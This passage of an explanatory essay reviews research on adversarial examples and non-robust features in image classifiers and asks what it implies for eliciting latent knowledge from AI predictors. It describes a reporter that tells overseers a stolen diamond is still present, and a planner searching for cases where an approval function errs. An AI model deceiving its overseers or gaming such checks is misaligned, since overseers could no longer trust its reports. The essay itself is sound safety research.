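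They chose the targets in two ways. For random targets, they picked a class for each picture by chance. For systematic targets, they replaced each class with the next one on the list, so all the pictures of one class got the same wrong label. They also ran both versions on photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, after grouping some of its classes into nine kinds of animal. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks on ordinary test pictures.

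| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, systematic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes that make up the nine groups are dog breeds, so a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if the test pictures kept those proportions. The altered training sets gave the networks no obvious reason to always answer "dog", but the CIFAR-10 results are clearer evidence. The CIFAR-10 results also carried over to CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with systematic ones.

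Other researchers have repeatedly reproduced the effect. After the journal *Distill* invited comments on the paper, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reported in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical commentators had reproduced the effect, and that nobody had tried and failed. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4% with systematic ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used random targets on five sets of small medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. The new networks reached 59.24% on tissue images (11% by guessing) and 81.62% on a pneumonia task (50% by guessing).

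*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to the comments, explains why this counts against treating adversarial examples as mere malfunctions. Suppose the first network had a quirk, such as a large weight on some pattern unrelated to cats in ordinary photographs. An attacker could exploit the quirk to make the network classify a picture as a cat. A second network trained on the altered pictures would learn to associate the pattern with cats, which wouldn't help it classify ordinary photographs. But the second network did well on ordinary photographs, so the changes must have included something that also goes with the target class in unaltered pictures.

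This would also explain Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since networks that learn from similar pictures are likely to pick up similar fragile clues. To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues made altered pictures with one network and used them to train networks of five other designs. The better a design learned from these pictures, the more often the first network's adversarial examples fooled a network of that design that had been trained normally.

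They did not claim that every adversarial example works this way. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some from which a new network could learn almost nothing about ordinary pictures.

### Why systematic targets are the harder test

Even when target labels are chosen at random, the attack can make a robust feature slightly predictive of them. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can shift by only 0.1. The feature is robust because this shift is much too small to make a cat look like a dog. Before the attack, the feature has no connection with the random labels. Afterwards, it equals 1.1 for cats labelled "cat", 0.9 for cats labelled "dog", −0.9 for dogs labelled "cat" and −1.1 for dogs labelled "dog". If "cat" counts as +1 and "dog" as −1, the average product of feature and label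 is now 0.1. A network that learned this weak correlation could tell ordinary cats from dogs perfectly without using any fragile feature.

With systematic targets, every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat". The attack reduces the feature from 1 to 0.9 for cats and raises it from −1 to −0.9 for dogs, so its average product with the assigned label is −0.9. A network that relies on this feature will learn to call cats dogs and so misclassify ordinary pictures. To do well on the test, the network has to use clues that the small change actually reversed, even though every visible clue in training points to a different answer.

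Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features contribute by training a simple classifier on only ten provably robust features. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so at least some of the 63.3% may not come from non-robust features. A more powerful classifier might have extracted more. With systematic targets, it got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%.

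A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues fits this. They made the systematic changes with an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool and which therefore adds few fragile clues to the pictures. A new network trained on these pictures got only 5.8% of ordinary pictures right. It scored 65.5% on the same test by the shifted labels, which count the next class on the list as correct, so it had learned what a person would learn from those pictures. The network trained on pictures altered with an ordinary network scored 43.7% by the true labels and 16.2% by the shifted ones, so it relied more on the fragile clues than on the visible ones.

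Whether a network favours fragile clues over visible ones evidently depends on how the images are changed. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with a limit of 8 brightness steps on each pixel value, the new network scored 23.7% by the true labels and 40.4% by the shifted ones. With a limit on the total change instead, the scores were 33.2% by the true labels and 27.3% by the shifted ones. Both true-label scores are well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the networks did learn from fragile clues.

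Systematic targets also guard against contaminated features such as *x*₁ + 100*z*. A small change can reverse the noise, *z*, but not the informative part, *x*₁, which keeps the value that goes with the original class. The new network would learn to connect that value with the wrong label, so if it depended on features of this kind, it would fail on ordinary pictures. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition alone, because it picks out features whose predictive part is itself fragile.

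### Non-robust does not mean imperceptible

The definition of a non-robust feature refers to pictures, labels, a function and a set of allowed changes, Δ. Human perception plays a part only when a researcher chooses Δ. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right choice depends on the subject area. Most work limits the size of the change to each pixel or to the picture as a whole, but researchers have also studied rotations, shifts and smooth distortions.

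The choice of Δ determines which features count as robust. If Δ includes turning a picture upside down, the difference between a handwritten 6 and a 9 becomes non-robust, even though anyone can see it. A feature can also be robust without people noticing it. Suppose pictures of one class had an average brightness of 0.50 and those of another had 0.54, with hardly any variation within each class. A change of total size 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 picture can shift its average brightness by at most 0.009, too little to close the gap. Yet a person looking at the pictures one at a time would probably not notice the difference.

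Ilyas and colleagues make a related point with a mathematical model in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of data. Suppose one measurement is centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while a second is centred on +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A change of 0.2 is only a fifth of a standard deviation in the first measurement, but it is four standard deviations in the second, enough to move it from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. They proved that the vulnerability in their model comes from this mismatch between how the attacker measures the size of a change and how the data vary. For a given total amount of variation, the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

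A more basic objection is that non-robustness, as defined, may not be a property of the pictures. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Given any robust feature, one can define another that agrees with it on every picture that could actually occur but gives misleading values on altered pictures. This second feature is as useful as the first but not robust. One has to test the network, rather than examine the data, to find out which feature it computes. The objection applies less to the relabelling experiments, because they test new networks on ordinary pictures.

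The relabelling experiments support the claim that some of what predicts a picture's label is too faint for people to notice in normal viewing. The changes were too small for a person to see the target class in the altered pictures, but they carried enough information to teach a network about ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues used sample pictures, not tests with human observers, as evidence of what people can see. The abstract of their 2019 paper goes further and calls non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", as if brittleness implied incomprehensibility. The experiments don't show that people could not understand the same patterns if someone enlarged them or pointed them out.

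It is also unclear how much an ordinary network depends on these patterns. The relabelling experiments show what a network can learn when the visible clues are useless or misleading, but in ordinary training those clues help. Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on the medical images, and estimated the benefit of the patterns at 2 to 12 percentage points. This estimate is rough because adversarial training may change more than a network's use of fragile clues.

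The altered pictures may not be essential. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly, collected 18,768 unaltered pictures that it had misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these got 49.7% of ordinary test pictures right. Wallace argues that the labels pass on some of what the first network learned, and that the adversarial changes do the same. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the useful features are what gets passed on. On either reading, the second network's accuracy shows that it received something predictive, but doesn't show what the pattern is or whether a person would recognise it.

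## How do fooled classifiers become an argument about untranslatable beliefs?

A fooled classifier and a dishonest reporter go wrong in different places. A classifier that labels a dog "ostrich" has reached the wrong answer itself, and a reporter that faithfully passed on its conclusion would say "ostrich" too. In the vault, the predictor has correctly worked out that the diamond is gone, but the reporter says it is still there. Adversarial examples therefore bear on ELK only indirectly, as evidence about the concepts that models use. The argument that connects them has four steps:

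1. Models make predictions from features that people do not notice.
2. Those features help determine what a model's concepts pick out, so its "cat" covers different things from ours.
3. Such concepts do not correspond to human ones in any simple way.
4. A direct translator therefore has to be complicated, and training may favour a human simulator instead.

None of the writers discussed here makes the whole argument. Ilyas and colleagues argued for the first step, mainly with their relabelling experiments. Philosophers and writers on AI safety have extended the claim from features to concepts. Christiano and colleagues argued for the last step, but they reasoned about imagined predictors rather than image classifiers.

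### From features to concepts

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, restates Ilyas and colleagues' finding in terms of concepts. He argues that adversarial attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all the human concepts and no others, and concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. His example of a non-human concept is a texture typical of sweaters. It predicts sweaters very well, but people don't rely on it, probably because other features are even more predictive and easier to recognise from a distance. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) applies the same point to language models and leaves open what the non-human concepts are.

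A network that identifies sweaters by an unfamiliar texture may still have our concept of a sweater. Freiesleben lists four kinds of feature that could separate sweaters from shoes: the shape that defines each, cues that people also use (such as pleats or shoelaces), cues that people do not use (such as the texture), and accidents of the dataset (such as the background). A network could use any of these and sort ordinary pictures of sweaters and shoes the same way.

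The piles may differ on pictures that ordinary data do not contain. Freiesleben notes that the data determine the best possible predictor only for inputs that have some chance of occurring, and that some adversarial attacks use inputs that have none. For those inputs, the label depends on which features the network happens to use. Davis (2024) writes in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that people may think they have trained a machine to recognise birds when it has learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace", a set of pictures that leaves out many obvious birds and includes many obvious non-birds. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024) also describes a "catastrophic mismatch" between human vision and the function that machines learn.

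Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure such sets. For each class in CIFAR-10, they considered every possible image to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident. They then estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in:

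*d* = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the amount of variation along direction *j*. The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 3,072 (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture) if it is equal in every direction. The result was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of a class. Most of the sampled "cats" looked like noise to people. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust averaged about 250.

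A CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence might mean little, because it has to choose one of ten labels even for noise. CLIP instead scores how well any picture matches any text, and Salvatore and colleagues found much the same with it. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat". The researchers adjusted noise until it scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom", and the pictures still looked like noise. The sets of high-scoring images for a string of gibberish had about the same dimension as those for real descriptions.

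These results are good evidence that a network's categories include things that ours do not. The comparison of dimensions is less exact, because it includes in the network's category whatever a search from noise can reach but limits the human category to photographs, even though people also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with faint noise added.

The results also do not depend on hidden cues. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in which the "cat" set nearly fills the space of possible images, so every picture of a dog lies close to it. Davis describes an experiment without hidden cues, in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. The network made no errors on 10 million test points. Yet its boundary between the classes was in the wrong place along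 most of its axes, so there had to be points on the spheres that it would misclassify. A model's category can therefore differ from ours simply because training fitted the boundary loosely. The difference may then be only an error, with no unfamiliar concept for a reporter to translate.

Freiesleben also discusses the philosopher Florian Boge, who denies that networks learn concepts. Boge thinks they develop proxies, which function like concepts in certain contexts but don't capture their meaning or their relations to other concepts. But he thinks some proxies could stand in for scientific concepts that people have not yet learned.

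### Which way the translation runs

Discussions of alien concepts usually ask whether people could understand a model's concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms, and excludes those that people could learn with effort or a good explanation. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly divides a model's representations into those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts and those they can't.

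ELK needs a translation in the opposite direction. Suppose *h* is the answer to a human question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ are the model's variables. A direct translator needs a function *g* such that

*h* = *g*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ).

The reporter does not need to express each *m* in human concepts. For example, a predictor might record what is at every position in space. Nobody could reconstruct that record from the statement "the diamond is in the vault", but a short procedure can get the statement from the record. A model could be full of concepts that people will never understand and still have a short direct translator, because narrow elicitation lets the reporter leave those concepts unexplained.

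The argument therefore needs the more specific claim that familiar human concepts are complicated functions of the model's variables. Christiano and colleagues make this point when they compare ELK with interpretability research, which tries to work out how networks compute their outputs. If a single neuron represented whether the diamond was in the room, researchers could read the answer from it, or training could find it easily. The problem is hard when *g* is very complicated, and hardest when *g* is more complicated than the predictor itself. A reporter could then create the structure that people were looking for instead of finding it in the model.

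Adversarial examples provide little evidence about the length of *g*, but there is some evidence that it can be short. Freiesleben describes a method by Been Kim and colleagues that records the values in one layer of a network for pictures with and without some human concept, then fits a linear classifier to separate them. Moving a picture's values along the direction the classifier finds shows whether the concept affects the network's predictions. Kim and colleagues found, for example, that a network used the colour red to recognise fire engines. The classifier is a weighted sum of one layer's values, which is a very short translation. But the method can mistake one concept for another. If the only orange things in the examples are basketballs, the direction labelled "basketball" may represent "orange" instead.

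It also cannot search for non-human concepts, because someone has to supply examples of the concept first. *Xeno-Interpretability* raises the general problem that researchers may find familiar concepts either because models mostly use them or because the methods mostly look for them. Adversarial attacks have the opposite bias. They search for changes that affect the network but not the person, so they will find differences even between a model and a person who nearly always agree.

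### What ARC wrote

ARC's 2021 report never mentions adversarial examples, though two of its footnotes come close. In one, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model with messy concepts might reason about a "messy tapestry of correlations". A classifier that combines thousands of weak clues seems to fit this description, but such correlations are not necessarily hard to translate. In the artificial task with 10,000 weak inputs, for example, the sign of their sum almost always gives the label.

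The other footnote is about the possibility that the model that predicts best keeps familiar variables but changes their meaning. Davis's bird classifier has a similar problem, since its output is still labeled "bird," but the label now covers a different set of pictures. The footnote does not mention classifiers.

Paul Christiano had discussed adversarial examples in 2018, in an exchange that Davis quotes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned, like those that adversarial examples expose, and did not think more computing power would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that a network needs more capacity and data to classify every altered picture correctly than to classify most pictures correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. He treated the errors as a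 matter of resources, not as a sign that networks think in untranslatable concepts. By 2024 Davis leaned towards thinking that better methods could fix the problem, partly because of experiments with human viewers.

Davis's main safety concern is also separate from the translation problem. A function that judges whether actions look good may be right about almost every natural case and still fail if a planner uses it to search an enormous number of unnatural ones, because the search might find the rare cases where the function's concepts go wrong. This could happen even if those concepts were easy to translate.

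### A different sense organ, cue or concept

"Alien" can refer to three differences between a model and a person, each with different consequences for a reporter. The table illustrates them with invented versions of the vault.

| Difference | Example | What the direct translator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sense organ | The predictor receives infrared pictures, which show a thief's body heat in the dark | Report the predictor's conclusion that someone is in the room |
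| Cue for the same thing | The predictor recognises the diamond by a faint pattern of scattered light, and people recognise it by its shape | Report the predictor's conclusion that the diamond is there |
| Concept | The predictor has no variable for the diamond, only variables that group parts of it with glass, lamps and shadows | Work out from many variables whether there is a diamond |

A different sense organ makes it harder for people to check the reporter. They may wrongly label a dark room "empty", which favours the human simulator. But this is the ordinary difficulty of ELK, which arises even when the concepts match, and it does not lengthen the translation.

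A predictor that relies on an unusual cue can be fooled when the cue appears without the diamond, but this need not make its knowledge harder to translate. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy that scatters light in the same way. If the copy fools the predictor, the predictor does not know that the diamond is gone, and ELK does not require a reporter to reveal what the predictor does not know. If the predictor detects the copy, something in its computation must distinguish glass from diamond, and the translator can use that.

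The relabelling experiments mainly show that networks and people use different cues for the same categories, since the hidden patterns helped new networks recognise ordinary cats and dogs. Some failures may reflect only how much weight a network gives to each cue. When a small change makes a network call a panda a gibbon, Freiesleben objects that the panda's shape should have outweighed any gibbon-like texture. A network could make this mistake even if it represented both shape and texture much as people do.

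The argument needs the AI's concepts to differ from ours, and it also needs a human question with a clear answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes flu to viruses while people attribute it to miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, since that is what people call whatever causes such outbreaks, unless someone poisoned the guests. But Christiano and colleagues would not count a mistake about miasma as a convincing failure of ELK, because the human idea is too vague to settle many cases. They need a question as clear as whether the diamond is in the room, and a model in which the answer is complicated to express.

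Image classifiers may be a poor guide to where untranslatable beliefs will arise. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo worries that an advanced AI might suddenly develop new concepts that break a working ELK translator. Del Rivo thinks this is unlikely for perceptual concepts, such as "dog", "table" or "this diamond". A weak system may recognise dogs by confused means, but once a system can pick them out reliably, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use. Del Rivo considers alien concepts very likely in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their concepts with more useful ones. Del Rivo does not mention adversarial examples, but if this view is right, adversarial pictures test the kind of concept least likely to become alien as AI improves.

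## Are these features knowledge of the world or by-products of training?

A reporter has to translate only what a predictor knows. If the faint patterns behind adversarial examples are accidents of training that carry no information about cats or diamonds, a reporter doesn't have to translate them. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are evidence that at least some patterns do carry such information, since networks that learned from them could classify ordinary photographs. The experiments don't settle how many adversarial examples work this way, whether the patterns matter to networks trained by other methods, or whether the patterns are separate from the things people see.

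### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

An ordinary adversarial attack can add real clues to a picture while also exploiting quirks of the network. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a picture of a dog as an aeroplane. Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so the change that raises the network's "aeroplane" score fastest may make the picture slightly bluer, and blueness is a real clue. The same change may also exploit quirks of that particular network that have nothing to do with aeroplanes. Nakkiran devised an attack that exploits such quirks without adding real clues.

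He trained ten more networks of the same design on the same pictures, each from a different random starting point. Let *L*(*f*, *x*, *c*) be the error of network *f* on picture *x* when *c* counts as the right answer. An ordinary attack on *f* looks for a slightly changed picture *x*′ that minimises *L*(*f*, *x*′, *t*), where *t* is the target class. Nakkiran's attack minimises

*L*(*f*, *x*′, *t*) + the average of *L*(*f*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*) over the ten other networks *f*ᵢ,

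where *y* is the true class. The first term pushes *f* towards the wrong answer, and the second holds the other networks to the right one. A real clue to the target class would mislead the other networks too and so raise the second term, which is why the attack tends to avoid such clues.

The table compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures, which could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps. The last two rows come from repeating the relabelling experiment with systematic targets (the next class on the list).

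| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Makes a newly trained network choose the same wrong class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's accuracy by the true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's accuracy by the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's pictures fooled the network they were designed to fool almost every time, but hardly ever fooled another network. A network trained on them learned what a person would learn from mislabelled pictures, so the changes contained almost nothing that goes with the target class in ordinary photographs. Crawford and colleagues repeated the test and got 7.8% accuracy by the true labels, or 11.3% when they chose the target classes at random, compared with 10% for guessing.

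Nakkiran also built a task that, he argues, contains no fragile clues to learn. Every picture is either all black (each value near −1) or all white (each near +1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each value, and a tenth of the pictures have the wrong label. A simple rule separates black from white even if an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 could then reverse its answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. In his explanation, the network first learns the right boundary between black and white, then has to bend it sharply to fit the wrong labels.

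In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can come from faults such as overfitting, but said Nakkiran's result fits their own account because other networks also learned nothing from the examples that failed to fool them. Better training would eventually remove all adversarial examples if every one came from a fault, but if some come from useful features, even a network without faults would still be vulnerable.

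### Which kind an attacker finds

Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to keep useful features out, which suggests that ordinary attacks usually include some. Crawford and colleagues measured how often this happens. They call an adversarial example an "adversarial bug" if it works without adding or removing any predictive feature of the data.

To classify a single example, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points and averaged the probabilities these copies gave to each class. They then calculated

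score = *D*(original picture, altered picture) / typical *D* between ordinary pictures of the two classes,

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A score of 1 means that the alteration changed the copies' answers as much as replacing a dog with a real cat would. A score near 0 means that it hardly affected them, so the attack exploited something peculiar to one network.

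The next table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures that scored below 0.10. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 steps | 39.6% | 16.2% |
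| 5 steps | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 steps | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks mostly exploited bugs, and the strongest almost never did. At 3 steps, the attack fooled the ordinary network on nearly every picture, and about two in five of its successes exploited bugs by this measure. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a predictive feature. Once an attacker can make a large enough change, the attack alters predictive features instead, probably because those features influenced the network most during training.

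Sharpness-aware training made bugs rarer but did not make the features harder to alter. The smallest change that altered predictive features averaged 0.013 (a little over 3 steps) with both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. This is good evidence that the two weaknesses are separate, since reducing one had almost no effect on the other.

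Crawford and colleagues also altered the adversarial pictures with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. The network kept its wrong answer 95.1% of the time for pictures from an ordinary attack, but only 3.9% of the time for pictures made by Nakkiran's method. For pictures made by Nakkiran's method, it returned to the right answer 85.7% of the time.

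The score tests only whether networks trained in the same way share a weakness. Such networks may agree and still be wrong, like thermometers from one faulty batch. The retraining results partly address this problem, since a new network trained on examples that fool the copies tends to learn something true about ordinary photographs. They don't settle it, because the new network learns from labels in the same way as the old one.

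### Training without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, changed the training method itself. They argued that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns, and they compared ordinary training on labelled pictures with three methods that use no labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar internal values for two versions of the same picture, for example after cropping or recolouring.
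- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove random noise.

Li and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures as Ilyas and colleagues had done, using an adversarially trained network to make a "robust" set and an ordinary network to make a "non-robust" set. They trained networks on each set by all four methods, then fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's internal values and tested it on ordinary pictures. Because some methods do better than others even with ordinary pictures, they calculated

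relative usefulness = accuracy after training on rebuilt pictures / accuracy after training on the originals.

They measured a feature's real usefulness by the lowest of the four results. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, which used only supervised training, the two kinds had scored almost the same, at 0.854 and 0.823.

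They also ran the experiment in reverse. They used networks trained by each of the methods without labels to make small changes to images, then trained networks on those images by all four methods. Each row below gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

| Method behind the changes | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
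| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

In every row, accuracy is highest for the method that produced the changes, although features from masked training helped contrastive training almost as much. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to one class's training pictures so that a network will associate it with that class.

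The comparison does not fit the original experiments very well. A backdoor mark predicts a class only in pictures where someone has planted it. The relabelled training sets helped networks classify ordinary test photographs, in which nobody had planted anything, so the patterns do carry information about those photographs. Li and colleagues show that other training methods make much less use of this information, but that could happen even if the patterns are real. For instance, contrastive learning rewards a network for ignoring changes of colour and framing, so the network could discard a faint pattern that is in fact correlated with cats.

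Some of the gap also depends on the design of the attack. When Li and colleagues attacked a network using the full contrastive objective, its accuracy as a classifier fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. An attack using a simplified objective lowered it to 33.2%, and a direct attack on the classification lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues accept that the boundary between training methods is not absolute.

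### Lens flares and other artefacts

A pattern can be useful for prediction even when much of its character comes from the process that reveals it. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate has wrongly considered only two options, random noise and real features of the world. He adds a third, artefacts, a category from signal processing. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps to show where a light source is and how bright it is, but the flare is not an object in the scene, and its shape and colour depend as much on the lens as on the light.

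His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and +1 can be approximated by adding up smooth waves:

(4/π) × (sin *x* + sin 3*x*/3 + sin 5*x*/5 + …).

Just after each jump, the sum overshoots and peaks at about 1.18 instead of 1. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump but never brings it below that height. The peak is a reliable guide to where the jump is, but it overstates the signal's strength there. Anyone who understands its cause can use it to locate the jump without mistaking its height for the signal's true value.

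Buckner leaves open whether non-robust features are artefacts or real features that people lack the equipment to detect. Many birds, for example, have an extra kind of colour-sensing cell and may see a striking contrast in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. Buckner connects this question to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", where "grue" means green before some future date and blue after it. Goodman thought we prefer "green" only because our practices already rely on it. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had given people a sense of similarity that tends to work. Buckner suggests that deep networks may start from a different sense of similarity, which might also work, and in some sciences might work better.

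To tell artefacts from real features, Buckner proposes working out which design choices produce which patterns, checking whether scientists can use a pattern to control the thing it predicts, and investigating the same question with several methods. A pattern that appears across methods is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The experiments of Li and colleagues amount to a test of this last kind, and non-robust features did badly. But Buckner also warns that researchers need to know which design choices matter to know what to vary. Several people with ordinary colour vision would all miss the contrast in the plumage, but the contrast would not be an artefact of the bird's eyes just because they all missed it.

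An artefact may still be part of a model's knowledge of the world. Suppose the vault's camera shows a flare because a thief is holding a torch just out of view. It would be a mistake to treat the flare as an object in the room, but a predictor that has learned how torches cause flares has information about the thief, and the owners would want the reporter to pass it on.

### Small parts of visible things

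If non-robust features do carry real information, it may be about things people already recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish two ways a feature could be fragile. It could respond to a statistical oddity of the dataset that is unrelated to anything visible, or to a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could alter that part without changing the animal's overall shape, and the alteration by itself would look meaningless. Springer and colleagues call features of the second kind entangled with robust ones.

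To look for entanglement between robust and non-robust features, researchers trained a network on relabelled pictures, so that it should rely on non-robust features. They then tested it on pictures rebuilt with an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the non-robust features were independent of the robust ones, the network would do no better than guessing. A better score would mean that its non-robust features respond to parts of the robust patterns.

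With random target labels, the network classified 21% to 23% of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, depending on how robust the rebuilding network was. Some of this accuracy could come from the leak of robust features that Goh measured, so Springer and colleagues repeated the test with systematic targets, where relying on robust features leads to wrong answers. The scores fell to 11% to 14%, against 10% for guessing. On nine groups of animals from ImageNet, the scores were 22% to 24%, against the roughly 11% that Springer and colleagues give for guessing, which is right if the groups are equally common in the test set.

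The CIFAR-10 result is a small excess, though Springer and colleagues treat it as a lower limit because the robust features were pulling the network towards wrong answers. A more serious difficulty is the assumption that the rebuilt pictures contain only robust features. Crawford and colleagues later found that such pictures still contain non-robust features, which could help the network whether or not they are parts of anything visible. They attribute this to the same entanglement. If a network builds its robust features out of many non-robust ones, any procedure that copies the robust features into a picture will copy non-robust ones too. Both studies suggest that the two kinds are hard to separate, but neither shows what share of the non-robust features are visible parts such as noses and whiskers.

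With entanglement, we could infer little about the concepts behind adversarial changes from how unfamiliar the changes look. A network could have a feature for dogs' noses, and a change designed to trigger it might still look like static, because the attacker only needs to add enough of the texture to raise the feature's value, without drawing a nose.

### Ordinary features that interfere

On another account, the features may all be familiar, and adversarial examples arise from the way a network stores them. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 dimensions, so it could store 1,000 features without overlap. If most features are absent from any one picture, it can store many more by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

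Suppose feature *j* is present to degree *x*ⱼ and its direction is *w*ⱼ, of length 1. The layer holds the sum of all the *x*ⱼ*w*ⱼ. Reading off feature *i* along its own direction then gives

*x*ᵢ + Σ *x*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ), where the sum is over every other feature *j*.

The second part is interference, which is zero only if the directions don't overlap. If 10,000 features point in random directions in 1,000 dimensions, any two overlap by about 0.025 on average, some positively and some negatively. When an ordinary picture contains 20 of them at full strength, the overlaps partly cancel and change the reading by only about 0.14. But an attacker who can shift all 10,000 by 0.01, each in whichever direction helps, can change the reading by about 2.5, which is more than the feature's real presence would add. Without overlap, the same attack would change the reading by 0.01.

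Many tiny changes add up, as in the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, but here the attacker may raise the reading for "cat" by adding traces of wheels, bricks and leaves, which have nothing to do with cats. The network could be very easy to fool even if each of the 10,000 features were an ordinary human concept. If this is the main cause of adversarial examples, we can learn very little about alien concepts from them, because they would result from crowding and would occur even in a network that used only human concepts.

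Elhage and colleagues found that small artificial networks were more vulnerable to adversarial examples the more features they stored per dimension. This correlation could instead arise because a network that has learned more features gives an attacker more useful features to exploit. Their measure of features per dimension also depends on the scale of the weights, which in many classifiers can grow without changing any answer. In the network they studied, however, the scale does affect the output, and a second measure that ignores scale broadly agreed with the first.

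Evidence from larger networks is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks resist attacks better than shallow, wide ones of similar size and accuracy. Superposition seems to predict the opposite if narrow layers have to hold more information per neuron. But a deep, narrow network can spread its features over more layers, so it may not be more crowded overall.

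Superposition doesn't easily explain the relabelling experiments either. If "cat" happened to overlap with "brick" in one network, learning to connect traces of brick with cats would not help a second network classify real photographs. The account could explain the second network's success if overlaps reflect real associations, for instance because networks tend to store "cat" near "whiskers". But then the changes would contain useful clues, as Ilyas and colleagues maintain. Accidental interference fits Nakkiran's examples better, since they affect only one network, and training other networks on them doesn't help those networks classify real photographs.

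### ARC's test of knowledge

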